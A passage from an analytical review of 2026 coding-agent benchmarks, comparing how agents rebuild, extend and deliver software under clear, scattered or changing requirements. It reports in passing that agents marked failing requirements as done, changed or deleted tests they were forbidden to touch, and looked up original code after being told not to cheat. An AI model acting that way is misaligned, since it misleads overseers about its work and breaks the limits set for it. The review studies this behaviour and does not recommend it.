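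The compiler also has serious limitations. The code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version was over 60, so it calls on GCC for that step. The agents' assembler and linker, which do the last stages of turning code into a runnable program, were still buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. Programs built with the compiler run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini "tried (hard!)" to fix several of these problems without full success, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The model dates from February 2026, and its improvement over Opus 4.5 suggests that these limits are rising quickly.

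*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, was generally impressed. He took the project as a sign that AI automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the software more important. He also expected AI to take over much of the rewriting and translation of existing programs. This is close to the two-part view.

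### Building from a written specification

Most new software has no original to run. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a precise enough document could replace a running original. The agent receives a list of requirements, the exact form of every command or function that users will call, and an empty folder. It has two hours and sees none of the tests. The 17 tasks come from open-source projects in six programming languages.

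The specifications are very detailed. One task is to build a program that reads configuration files. The program must let users choose how it converts decimals, and their choice must not affect whole numbers. A hidden test checks that 0.1 comes through as exactly 0.1, without the tiny rounding error that computers normally introduce.

GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in the Codex scaffold. The whole set took just over four hours and cost $81. On the two tasks it failed, its programs passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 tasks in the OpenCode scaffold. In other scaffolds, the same two models solved 12 and 11. Each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, so some of the difference may be due to chance. No model solved the task of building a library of navigation software.

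Agents therefore don't always need visible tests or a running copy of the original program. A good document was enough for the best models of late 2026, at least for single tools and libraries. Weaker models had more basic problems. Of the 172 unsuccessful runs across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, 51 never received a complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything.

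Whole business applications have proved harder. SWE-Marathon is a set of 20 long tasks, such as reproducing libraries, copying web applications and speeding up algorithms. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, August 2026) added 12 tasks in which agents had to copy commercial products, including the scheduling service Calendly and the online shop software Shopify. Agents started with an empty folder and a written specification. Automatic tests checked how each copy handled data, and another AI agent tried to use it in a web browser.

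The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 74% of the checks on average. Across all eight models, the products passed 79% of the checks on logging in, but 50% of those on simultaneous requests and 43% on dates and times. In 22 of 24 attempts to build Shopify, two customers could both buy the last item in stock. In 16 of 24 attempts to build Calendly, two people could book the same slot.

The clinic's booking website could fail in the same way. The program could check that a slot is free for one patient, check the same slot for a second patient before saving the first booking, and confirm both. Every test passes if the developer tests one booking at a time, so someone has to think of testing two bookings at once to find the bug.

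These failures are a problem for the two-part view. Calendly's specification ruled out double booking, so what the customer wanted was already settled, yet most of the agents still got this requirement wrong. Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best models in *Zero2Repo*, were not among the eight. They would need results from newer models on the same products to support that defence.

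Some products contained working features that nobody could use. GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, which tracks customers and sales, passed about 85% of the automatic tests but only about 14% of the checks in the browser, because users could not reach much of what the agent had built. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Chauhan and colleagues found instead that actions appeared to succeed on the screen when the underlying data was wrong or had not changed.

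### How much agents may remember

The target programs in MirrorCode are open source, so the models probably read their code in training, and agents may sometimes recall it instead of working out how to write it. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them, and expects agents to do about as well on code they have never seen.

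Changing the programming language is another way to check whether models rely on remembered code, since code remembered in one language is less useful in another. When *ProgramBench* required a different language from the original program, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 dropped noticeably, all three GPT models improved slightly, and the other models' scores hardly changed. Memory may have helped the Claude models in the original language, or they may have been less skilled in the languages they switched to.

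*Zero2Repo* offers a third comparison. Its first 11 tasks come from well-known projects, chosen because models had very likely seen them, while the other six are mostly more obscure. In the published results, agents succeeded in 100 of 198 attempts at the well-known projects (51%) and 34 of 108 at the others (31%). Excluding the navigation library, which no agent solved, raises the second figure to 38%. The obscure projects may be harder, but the gap is about what one would expect if models' memory of the projects helped. The gap was much smaller for the best combination, GPT-6 Astra with Codex, which solved 10 of the 11 well-known projects and 5 of the other 6.

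The C compiler raises the same issue. Carlini calls it a "clean-room" project because the agents had no internet access. The term normally means that the programmers writing the copy have never read the original, but Claude had very likely read the code of several C compilers.

Internet access would make it easier for agents to cheat. When *ProgramBench* gave agents internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of language models flagged 20% to 36% of attempts by three of the four models tested, mostly for looking up the original code. The panel's verdicts were split on 40% to 57% of those models' attempts, so these figures are uncertain.

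An agent's memory of existing programs matters less to the question of general intelligence than it may seem, because human programmers also rely on programs they have seen, and much commercial software resembles what already exists. But a company's private system may not closely resemble any public code, so scores on famous open-source programs probably overstate how well agents would rebuild it.

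### What someone had already decided

The results are strong evidence that size alone does not stop agents. Programs of 16,000 to 100,000 lines need an overall structure, and agents devised structures that worked. A supporter of the generality view could reply that a good structure should also be easy to extend. MirrorCode cannot test this, because the work ends when the copy matches the original. In the compiler project, the agents did have to keep adding features, and they were struggling by the end.

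However, the agents did not have to decide what the programs should do. Gotree's developers had already chosen which commands biologists would want, what each should print, and how to respond to a mistake. A copy has to reproduce all these choices, even the bad ones, along with any bugs that the tests cover.

*ProgramBench* compares running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen in a particular case. But running the program gives an immediate, consistent answer for every input, while real managers are busy, contradict themselves, and often have not thought about the question. For example, if a subscription system with a pause feature already existed, an agent could pause a gift subscription and see what happens, even though the manager who first asked for the feature may not have known what should happen.

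Clark infers from MirrorCode that if agents can rebuild a program just by using it, they might learn to reproduce other things they can observe only from outside, and perhaps eventually build an industrial civilisation of their own. But agents can query a program thousands of times for almost nothing and compare its output with that of their own copy, character by character, and they can't do anything like this with a factory or a hospital ward.

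Companies often want to move an old system to a modern programming language without changing what it does, as Reco did with JSONata. Developers can settle most questions about what the new system should do by running the old one, and can check the result against it, so these projects resemble MirrorCode much more than they resemble building a new product. Someone still has to decide which of the old system's oddities customers depend on and which the company would rather drop.

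## How often agents deliver a whole feature or product

For several years, researchers compared coding agents mainly by their scores on SWE-bench, a collection of mostly small changes to open-source projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 problems from 12 projects, 850 of them from the web framework Django. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, estimate that only about a fifth of the problems require a new feature. They also report that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard selection of 500 problems, rose from below 10% to over 70% within a year. By November 2026, according to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 89.4% of these 500 problems and GPT-6 Astra 84.4%. Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress, so researchers have built benchmarks of whole features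 and products.

FeatureBench, from February 2026, is one of these. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpec*, put its average task at about 800 lines of code, against about 32 for SWE-bench. Zhou and colleagues made its 200 tasks from 24 Python projects by removing features that already worked:

1. Their software ran a project's tests and recorded which functions called which.
2. It deleted the code that served only the chosen feature, then checked that the feature's tests now failed and a sample of other tests still passed.
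3. The agent received a description of the feature, including the exact form of the functions that the tests would call, and had to write the missing code.

A FeatureBench task counts as solved only if every test passes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of FeatureBench tasks, compared with 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5% of FeatureBench tasks. On average, their code passed just over 40% of the tests for the new features. The agents had a fairly precise specification, so unclear requirements cannot explain most of the failures.

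Results from July 2026 were only slightly better. In the CodeSpec method, an agent lists the pieces of code that a feature needs and how they connect, then turns the list into automatic checks to run while it works. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CodeSpec solved 28 of the 200 tasks and passed 50% of tests on average, while the same model in the Claude Code scaffold solved 23 and passed 41%. But on a selection of 100 tasks, a much simpler scaffold solved 24 and CodeSpec only 17, although CodeSpec passed more tests on average. An attempt with CodeSpec cost about 16 cents, so stronger models with larger budgets would probably do better.

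### Requests from real companies

FeatureBench takes its tasks from public code. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents PACE-Bench, a benchmark of 43 tasks drawn from a company's internal development records. Most of the team worked at Alibaba's online shopping group. For each task, the agent gets an existing repository and a product requirements document that sets out business rules, technical limits and conditions for acceptance. The median task involved changing 1,465 lines in 15 files, compared with about 15 lines in one file for SWE-bench.

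Experts in the business audited 750 criteria for the finished work. A language model then rated whether each agent's code met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Its ratings matched the consensus of three human reviewers 95.2% of the time. A delivery counts as complete if it scores at least 95 out of 100 and meets every criterion at least partly.

| Model, in the same scaffold | Average score | Complete deliveries |
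|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 | 6 of 43 (14.0%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.8 | 4 (9.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 3 (7.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.3 | 1 (2.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.0 | 4 (9.3%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52.1 | 1 (2.3%) |

Most of the 11 combinations of model and scaffold scored between 52 and 78, but even the best one fully delivered only one request in seven. The other models' complete-delivery rates are too close to rank them, since a single task changes a rate by more than two percentage points. Liu and colleagues did not test the newest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

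PACE-Bench also scored the changes that the company's developers had originally accepted. These averaged 98.35 and fell short on only 14 of the 750 points, so at least 29 of the 43 changes met every point. The tasks were therefore achievable, but the developers had made these changes with coding agents and had clarified the request along the way in 32 cases. The researchers also based the 750 points partly on the accepted changes, which gave those changes an advantage. The results suggest that a developer and an agent together can usually finish the work, but PACE-Bench did not test developers working alone.

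Results on other companies' code are somewhat higher. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks based on private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Each model attempted each task eight times. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%.

One Real-SWE task is to repair a billing service that issues invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside service that determines the rate from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever business they buy from. If the outside service rejects an address, the program must report the problem but still issue the invoice. The instructions state these rules, but the agent must learn from the code how the company records each kind of business.

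Real-SWE gives a very rough estimate because it has only ten tasks, so a model that always solves one more gains ten percentage points. Specific Labs is also a commercial company and presumably benefits if AI developers believe they need tests on private code. Still, on both Real-SWE and PACE-Bench, models that solve more than four-fifths of SWE-bench Verified fail most requests of this kind.

Agents also had low rates of complete delivery on two benchmarks with more complicated working conditions. The best result on *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where each request builds on the agent's earlier code, was 18.5%. In SWE-CoWork's simulated company, the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of their assignments, according to the news report *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026).

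### Web products built from nothing

Agents have done much better at building new web products. Replit sells a platform on which people create software by describing what they want to an agent. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes the benchmark Replit uses to choose the platform's models. The benchmark has 17 web products modelled on widely used software. An agent builds each product through a series of feature requests, 241 in all. Another agent then tests the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans. A build passes only if it passes every test plan for that product.

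In November 2026, the three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans, but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model delivered one. But over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% on the eight products that Replit has published, while the cost of a build fell by more than half.

Replit has an interest in showing that agents can build whole products. But it also needs accurate scores to choose its models, and it keeps nine products private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. A more serious limitation may be that a browser agent judges a product as a user would. Chauhan and colleagues found that agents' copies of Shopify often sold the last item to two customers at once, which one user clicking through one plan at a time would probably not notice.

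Another test of web applications shows similar progress. *Vibe Code Bench* has 100 written specifications and also uses a browser agent to check the results. The best score in its 2026 conference paper was 61.8%. By 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 93.77% on Vals AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, taking about 41 minutes per application and costing about $22 for each.

Some tests of new software give worse results. *VibeSWEBench* covers two real backend projects, the parts of a web service that users do not see, and scores agents with test suites that people have checked. GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold scored 20.87% overall. Performance fell from 36.11% on bug repairs to 2.56% on new builds. In February 2026, Lu, Zhang and colleagues reported in *ProjDevBench* that agents' submissions passed 27.38% of the time on 20 university programming projects, such as interpreters and storage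 systems. Some of these programs had to run within strict limits on time and memory.

The age of the models explains some of these differences, and the type of product probably matters too. Models have trained on many online shops and booking sites, and a browser agent checks mainly what appears on the screen. The tests in *VibeSWEBench* and *ProjDevBench* check behaviour that is harder to see and perhaps less common in the models' training data.

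### What the failure rates imply

A 98% pass rate and a 65% complete-delivery rate may look inconsistent, but simple arithmetic accounts for most of the difference. ViBench 2.0 has 544 plans for 17 products, an average of 32 each. If a model has a 98% chance of passing each plan, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 32 is:

0.98^32 ≈ 0.52

The observed rate of up to 65% is a little higher. Both figures are the best among three models and may come from different models. If they come from the same model, its failures are slightly clustered, so a build with one failed plan is more likely than average to have another. A 2% failure rate across 32 plans averages 0.64 failures per build. If 35% of builds contain all of these failures, those builds average about 1.8 failed plans each. If the failures were as clustered as possible, with every plan failing in the bad builds and none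 in the others, 98% of the products would have worked.

The evidence for clustering in ViBench 2.0 is weak, however. A pass rate that rounds to 98% could be between 97.5% and 98.5%, which gives an expected complete-delivery rate of 44% to 62%. Products with fewer plans are also easier to complete, which raises the expected average slightly. The results therefore look much like those of an agent that makes occasional, scattered mistakes.

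The same calculation gives a very different result for features in existing code.

| Benchmark and model | Checks per task | Average result | Expected complete deliveries if failures were independent | Observed complete deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViBench 2.0, strongest models | 32 on average | Up to 98% | 52% | Up to 65% |
| PACE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 on average | 78 out of 100 | About 1% | 14% |
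| FeatureBench, GPT-5.1-Codex | At least 10 | 42% | At most 0.02% | 12.5% |

The comparison is approximate, because PACE-Bench gives credit for partly covered points and counts a delivery as complete even if it falls slightly short. But the differences in the lower two rows are far too large for this to explain. Agents evidently complete some tasks and do badly on others, rather than making a few random mistakes in each.

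Clustering raises the complete-delivery rate for a given average, but it may also make the remaining failures harder to remove. An agent that checks its work a little more carefully will finish more of every kind of product if its mistakes are scattered. But if they are concentrated in particular tasks, those tasks may require something the agent cannot do. A less serious explanation for clustering is that a single mistake can fail many checks at once. If an agent gives a function the wrong name, for example, every test that calls the function will fail, and correcting the name may fix them all.

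The arithmetic also helps explain how complete delivery can rise so suddenly. If the published products in ViBench 2.0 also average 32 plans and failures are independent, the rise from 3% to 53% means the pass rate for each plan rose from about 90% to 98%, a fivefold drop in failures. To complete 90% of builds, a model would have to pass about 99.7% of plans, which would require a further drop of roughly sixfold. On this estimate, a second improvement of similar size would make complete delivery routine for products of this kind, though the last failures may be harder to remove than the first.

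### What agents leave out

When Liu and colleagues sorted the points that agents lost on PACE-Bench by cause, incomplete code and missing integration together accounted for 72%. Missing integration means the agent wrote a component but did not connect it to the rest of the program. In the subscription example, an agent might write code that pauses a subscription correctly but never add it to the account page, so no customer can use it.

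This is the same kind of mistake as in GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, which had working features that users could not reach. Anyone who tried the feature would notice immediately, so the mistake should be easy to correct through testing. But the agents on PACE-Bench seldom finished with a successful test. In the ten configurations for which Liu and colleagues report figures, the agent successfully ran the project's checks after its last edit in at most 17 of the 43 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 tasks in the common scaffold and 16 in Codex, but completed 6 tasks in each.

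Running the whole service may have been impractical. Liu and colleagues say that full tests would require costly copies of the company's services and data, so they score the code with a language model instead. If the agents could not run these services either, PACE-Bench shows how they do when much of the feedback is missing, which makes it a poor test of the iteration view.

In one case, the agent missed a connection that belonged in the application's entry point, the file where the program starts, because it never saw that file. The scaffold supplied nearby files first, and they filled the available space. The company's engineers changed the scaffold to supply different information at each stage of the work, within the same limit. This and other changes raised Claude Opus 4.5's average score from 59.4 to 63.0 over three versions of the scaffold, but with each version, the agent completed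 only one of the 43 tasks.

Other failures are harder to attribute to poor tools. Liu and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the share of their points that a developer had to infer from the document's purpose instead of reading directly. Eight models scored an average of 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the points needed inference, and 56.8 where more than half did. The number of points, the length of the document and the size of the change had almost no relation to the score. This agrees with the evidence from MirrorCode that size alone is not the main obstacle.

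The result about inference is tentative, because Liu and colleagues examined twelve possible explanations, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level once they corrected for this. It is still what supporters of the generality view and the two-part view would predict, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks agents merely need more documentation. On 28 of the tasks, the researchers gave Qwen3.7-Max extra information about the company's code, such as its conventions and how its components fit together. The average score changed by between −1.5 and +0.7 points, depending on the type of information.

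### Unreliable agents or missing understanding

Repeated attempts help to tell these apart, because an agent that lacks some necessary understanding should keep failing the same tasks. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max three times on every PACE-Bench task, which makes it possible to divide the 750 points by how often the model covered them:

- 33% in all three runs
- 35% in one or two runs
- 32% in none

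The middle group mostly reflects unreliability, although the judge's inconsistency may have enlarged it. The last group looks more like missing ability. An agent that always matched its best run on each point would cover 68% of the points instead of 53%, but would still miss almost a third. The model completed three tasks in its first run, and the other two runs added only one more.

*SWE-Nexus* (2026) gives more evidence of persistent failure. Its tasks come in three sizes, and 12 models in the Claude Code scaffold solved an average of 55.2% of the easy ones, 20.4% of the medium ones and 7.4% of the hard ones. With four attempts at each task, they solved 10.2% of the hard ones. If every attempt at a hard task had a 7.4% chance of success, they would have solved about 26%. Most of the hard tasks were evidently beyond these models, even with repeated attempts. The best model tested was Claude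 Opus 4.8, so newer models may be able to solve many of these tasks.

Supporters of the iteration view can reply that starting again is not iterating, since an agent that makes four separate attempts without learning why the first failed may repeat the same mistake each time. There is some evidence that testing and repair help. Across the 16 models in the *Vibe Code Bench* paper, those that tested their own applications more also scored higher (a correlation of 0.72), but testing may not be the cause, since better models may simply test more.

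Working for longer does not always help. Lu and colleagues found that agents did worse on *ProjDevBench* projects that took more rounds of interaction, and suggested that agents have trouble turning long debugging into progress. But difficult projects need more rounds anyway, so this too is only a correlation. Results were more mixed on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), whose 77 tasks include many kinds of work besides programming. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of them. Many runs kept improving for a long time, even when they never fully succeeded, but a large share of the total cost went into the last hour of runs that failed. Some of those agents may have needed only more time, while others had probably stopped making progress.

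The two-part view has its own difficulty, because it implies that agents should complete most tasks once somebody has settled the requirements, and in one test they did not. *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) tested six combinations of model and scaffold on projects that agents had to take over partway through. With the full history of earlier conversations, the agents succeeded in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). Supplying the correct requirements raised that only to 18 (8.11%).

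When agents had the correct requirements, the programs still built in 96% of attempts and passed the tests for existing features in 91%, but only 9% passed the tests for the requested change. Attempts may have failed because those tests expected details that the requirements didn't specify. Zhou and colleagues specified the exact form of each function in FeatureBench because automatic tests can otherwise reject a valid solution. Unless this explains most of the failures, the agents had serious trouble implementing requirements that somebody else had already worked out.

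Together with the results on web products, this suggests that unreliability is the main problem for only some kinds of software. The best models already pass nearly every plan for a familiar type of web product, and their remaining mistakes look scattered. In long-established company code, agents repeatedly miss the same requirements, and more attempts or documents have helped only a little. The generality view predicts that agents will rarely deliver complete software in either setting, so the rapid improvement on ViBench 2.0 counts against it. The persistent failures on company code count against the simplest form of the iteration view, in which more attempts are enough.

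An incomplete delivery can still be useful. *NL2Repo-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of large software libraries, warns that a single verdict on a whole task misses partial work, while the share of tests passed can overstate it. Alibaba's own figures suggest how valuable partial work might be. As the company introduced and improved its coding agents between February and August, the median share of the agents' code that developers adopted rose from 65% to 86%, and the average time to deliver a requirement fell from 30 days to 14. Alibaba had no comparison group, so other changes at the company may have contributed. But developers apparently found the agents worth using, even though the agents seldom finished a request alone and developers had to complete the missing parts themselves.

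## What happens when requirements are unstated, scattered or changing

The generality view makes its clearest prediction about work where nobody gives the developer a full list of requirements. To add the subscription pause, an agent might have to notice that the request does not mention gift subscriptions, find the colleague who knows about them, and spot that the colleague's answer contradicts an old policy document. It would also have to decide which gaps are worth asking about. If all this takes general intelligence, agents should fail at it even when they could get the answers by asking. On the two-part view, agents should also fail, but only until somebody settles the specification. Researchers can therefore test both views by comparing how agents perform with and without the full requirements.

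### A simulated company with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 assignments in a simulated software company, each based on a different real repository. The company has 26 simulated colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code on average and touches 60 files, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German news report.

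If the subscription pause were one of these assignments, it might go like this:

1. The agent receives a handover note of about 200 words, which says that customers should be able to pause.
2. It searches the project board, documents, chat records and past code changes. An old document says that paused customers lose access to their lessons, but in a later chat someone promises that they will keep it.
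3. It works out who is responsible for each open question. On average, six colleagues hold the requirements for an assignment, so it might ask finance about credit for unused days and support about backdating.
4. The finance colleague is busy and asks it to wait, so it has to remember to ask again.
5. It resolves the contradiction about access, writes the code and tests it.
6. It writes a note for the next developer about what is finished and what is not.

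The agent has eight hours. Hidden tests then check the result, and the assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the other nine | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

These results support the generality view less strongly than they appear to, because Xuan also gave two of the models all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed nearly 79% of the tests but still completed exactly eight assignments. If each assignment had six requirements and the agent's failures were independent, an improvement of this size would have raised the completion rate from about 6% to 24%. Evidently, in almost every assignment it failed, the agent got something wrong even when it had all the requirements.

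The two-part view doesn't fit this result any better, since it implies that settling the specification should have led to many more completed assignments. That happened in *SWE-Clar*, where GPT-5.6 Luna did much better with full requirements than after questioning the client. The size of the assignments may explain why the results differ, because a change to 60 files offers many more chances to miss something.

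### Where the requirements got lost

Claude Opus 5.5 obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. The figures below, from Xuan and KIberblick, show what went wrong at each stage.

| Stage | Failure | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Took the first question about an item on the project board to the wrong colleague | About 7% of first questions |
| Following up | Never asked again after a colleague said to wait | 153 of 450 times (34%) |
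| Building | Knew the requirement but wrote code that failed its test | 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement |
| Finishing | Stopped while assigned work remained | 49 runs |
| Reporting | Listed a requirement as done when it failed its tests | 255 of 826 requirements (31%) |

The model was best at working out whom to ask, the task that seems to require the most understanding of the company. Several of its other failures look like poor record-keeping. A scaffold could keep a list of unanswered questions and prevent the agent from finishing until it had dealt with them all. Xuan likewise identifies tracking requirements from the first question to the handover as a key challenge.

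A supporter of the generality view could reply that competent employees keep such lists without being told to. But a person who forgets to chase an email does not lack general intelligence, and most offices use reminders because people forget. The failures in building are harder to explain as forgetting to follow up, because the agent already had the information.

Some agents also broke explicit instructions. In 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests, they changed or deleted test code.

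Requirements can also be scattered across old conversations. In one condition of the project-takeover study, Chen gave agents only the parts of the history that a filtering method had selected as relevant. The agents succeeded in 6 of 222 attempts, compared with 11 when they had the full history. The numbers are too small to show that filtering does harm, but there is no sign in them that agents failed because they had too much to read.

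*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) provides a useful comparison from office work. It tested 18 models on a nine-hour working day in 56 simulated companies, each with 15 colleagues and a handbook of procedures. The agent had to do its routine duties while coordinating a project with subtasks that only colleagues could complete. A day counted as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models solved fewer than 20%.

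So the best models can often coordinate with simulated colleagues for a whole day without a serious mistake. This suggests that completion rates on SWE-CoWork are low largely because models must coordinate while making a large change to unfamiliar code. But the comparison is loose because the two benchmarks had different leading models and may differ in how difficult their simulated colleagues are to work with.

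### Requirements that arrive in stages

Customers often add requirements after trying a first version. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a benchmark built around this, with 61 tasks from 34 repositories.

In one task, the user wants to add a "Grow" menu to Excalidraw, an online whiteboard. The menu should create a new shape connected to an existing one. Once this works, the user asks for the connecting lines to reroute when somebody drags a shape, and can report the fault if a line stays where it was. The task has six stages. At each one, the evaluators check everything the user has requested so far and the program's original features, so an agent that gets the lines to move but breaks the Grow menu has not completed the stage.

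Feng and colleagues ran 12 models on every task under three conditions. In the first, the agent received all the requirements at the start and had one session to meet them. In the second, it received them in stages. In the third, it received them in stages along with reports of what was not working, and had up to two attempts at repair in each stage. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three.

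| Model | All requirements at the start | In stages | In stages, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

All 12 models did worst when they knew all the requirements from the start. This doesn't mean that ignorance of the requirements is harmless, because agents in the other conditions eventually learned every requirement without having to ask. They also had several sessions instead of one, with a smaller job in each. The evaluators left out of each new request whatever the program could already do, so the agent could tell from the request what was missing.

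The experiment therefore cannot measure how much not knowing the requirements hurts performance. To separate the causes, researchers could give an agent the full list and then send it back to check its work as many times as in the staged condition. Greenblatt found that agents tend to stop too early, so the extra checks alone might close much of the gap.

The results partly support the iteration view, since drafts and feedback raised the average completion rate by more than half. But when a stage failed its checks and the agent received an explicit fault report, the program became fully correct within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. Even when an agent repaired the requirement in question, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Of the requirements that had worked earlier, 11.4% failed when the evaluators rechecked them at a later stage.

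Feng and colleagues also found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had not tested what the user would do, or had tested an internal component or stand-in instead. For example, a routine for merging data might pass the agent's own test while the live service still used the old code. Similarly, in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), requests failed almost as often after the agent's tests passed (8.3%) as they did overall (8.6%).

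Feng and colleagues classified the 147 groups of requirements that users added after the first request. For 42 of them, earlier requests had indicated the general direction, and for 16 of those 42 they had also determined the exact behaviour. Another 85 depended on something the user had not yet said or discovered. Even a more intelligent developer could not have supplied most of these at the start, which fits Rich and Waters's claim that requirements cannot be complete. However, the researchers planned the stages themselves, starting from public requests, so the proportions may differ with real customers.

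When agents received information they could not have had before, they implemented the new behaviour correctly on the first response 77.3% of the time. They were much better at adding what the user had just requested than at repairing a program with several faults.

### Users who are vague, mistaken or change their minds

Bug reports raise a different problem, because the user may be wrong. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that exports dates one day early because it converts the time zone twice. One user reports the early dates precisely, another says only that the export "looks off", and a third insists that the time zone is fine and blames the template. An agent that trusts the third user will look for the bug in the template instead of the time zone conversion.

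The simulated users in UserSWE describe the symptom clearly or vaguely, and they suggest the right cause, a wrong one, an irrelevant one or none, which makes eight combinations. A user's manner changes from one message to the next, following patterns measured in 20,859 real sessions with a company's coding assistant. Just over half of the sessions that changed code began with a clear symptom and no suggested cause.

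Wu and colleagues gave 11 agents 72 tasks, with up to eight turns of conversation for each. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in a single turn, 31.9%. GPT-6 Astra solved the most by the eighth turn, 81.9%. Solving a task sooner earned a higher score:

score = (K + 1 − k) / K

Here K is the maximum number of turns and k is the number used. With a limit of eight, a success on the first turn scores 1, one on the third scores 0.75 and one on the eighth scores 0.125. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn, so asking a question lowers the score less than a failed repair does. By this measure Claude Opus 5 came first and GPT-6 Astra only fourth, so the best agent may depend on how many turns the user is willing to take.

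The large gain over eight turns comes from test feedback as well as from learning what the user wants. Tests run after every turn, and unless the agent has asked a question, the simulated user normally raises the most serious remaining failure. This user is sometimes vague or mistaken but always finds the faults, as a customer with a professional tester would. The result supports the iteration view where such feedback exists.

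A smaller study, *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026), suggests how vagueness might do harm. It simulated three kinds of user: one who makes precise corrections, one who makes broad requests and leaves the details to the agent, and one who changes direction partway through. The study tried all three on a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. An agent working from the original bug report fixed the bug by changing one line. With the vague user, the agent also fixed it but rewrote so much code that ten previously passing tests failed. It succeeded with the other two users.

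This is one example with an old, small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 11 tasks, the agent made the target tests pass in two cases with the precise user, two with the changeable user and one with the vague user, so the pilot cannot show which kind of user is hardest to work for. But the example does show how an unclear request could plausibly damage a program, if the agent takes the missing detail as permission to change more.

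Users also edit the code while an agent is working on it. According to *SWE-Touch*, current models largely lack the ability to notice such edits, resolve conflicts with their own work and retest the affected behaviour.

### When success on the examples does not carry over

Some requirements go unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. If a shop owner supplies 20 example complaints and asks for a program that sorts complaints by urgency, the program must also work on new complaints, even if the owner doesn't say so. The unstated time limit in Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe assignment is the same kind of common-sense requirement.

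Coding agents often failed to meet this requirement in *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether they can build other AI agents from a description. In runs that scored 90 or above by the end of development, the finished agents averaged only 9.9 on cases the coding agent had not seen. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports that 20 of 50 attempts to create an agent, across 25 tasks, scored zero. Some agents did poorly because they did not run properly, and others because they were fitted too closely to the examples.

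The drop from above 90 to 9.9 probably overstates how badly a typical run generalises. A run that fits its examples too closely gets a high score during development, so choosing high-scoring runs also selects for this fault. But a customer would choose the same way, accepting the program that did well in the demonstration.

This is a serious problem for the iteration view, since repeated testing against the same examples can raise the score without improving the product. It is weaker evidence for the generality view, because a well-known remedy, holding back some of the examples for a final test, needs no great judgement. An agent could do this routinely if it were instructed or trained to.

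### Whether simulated users are a fair test

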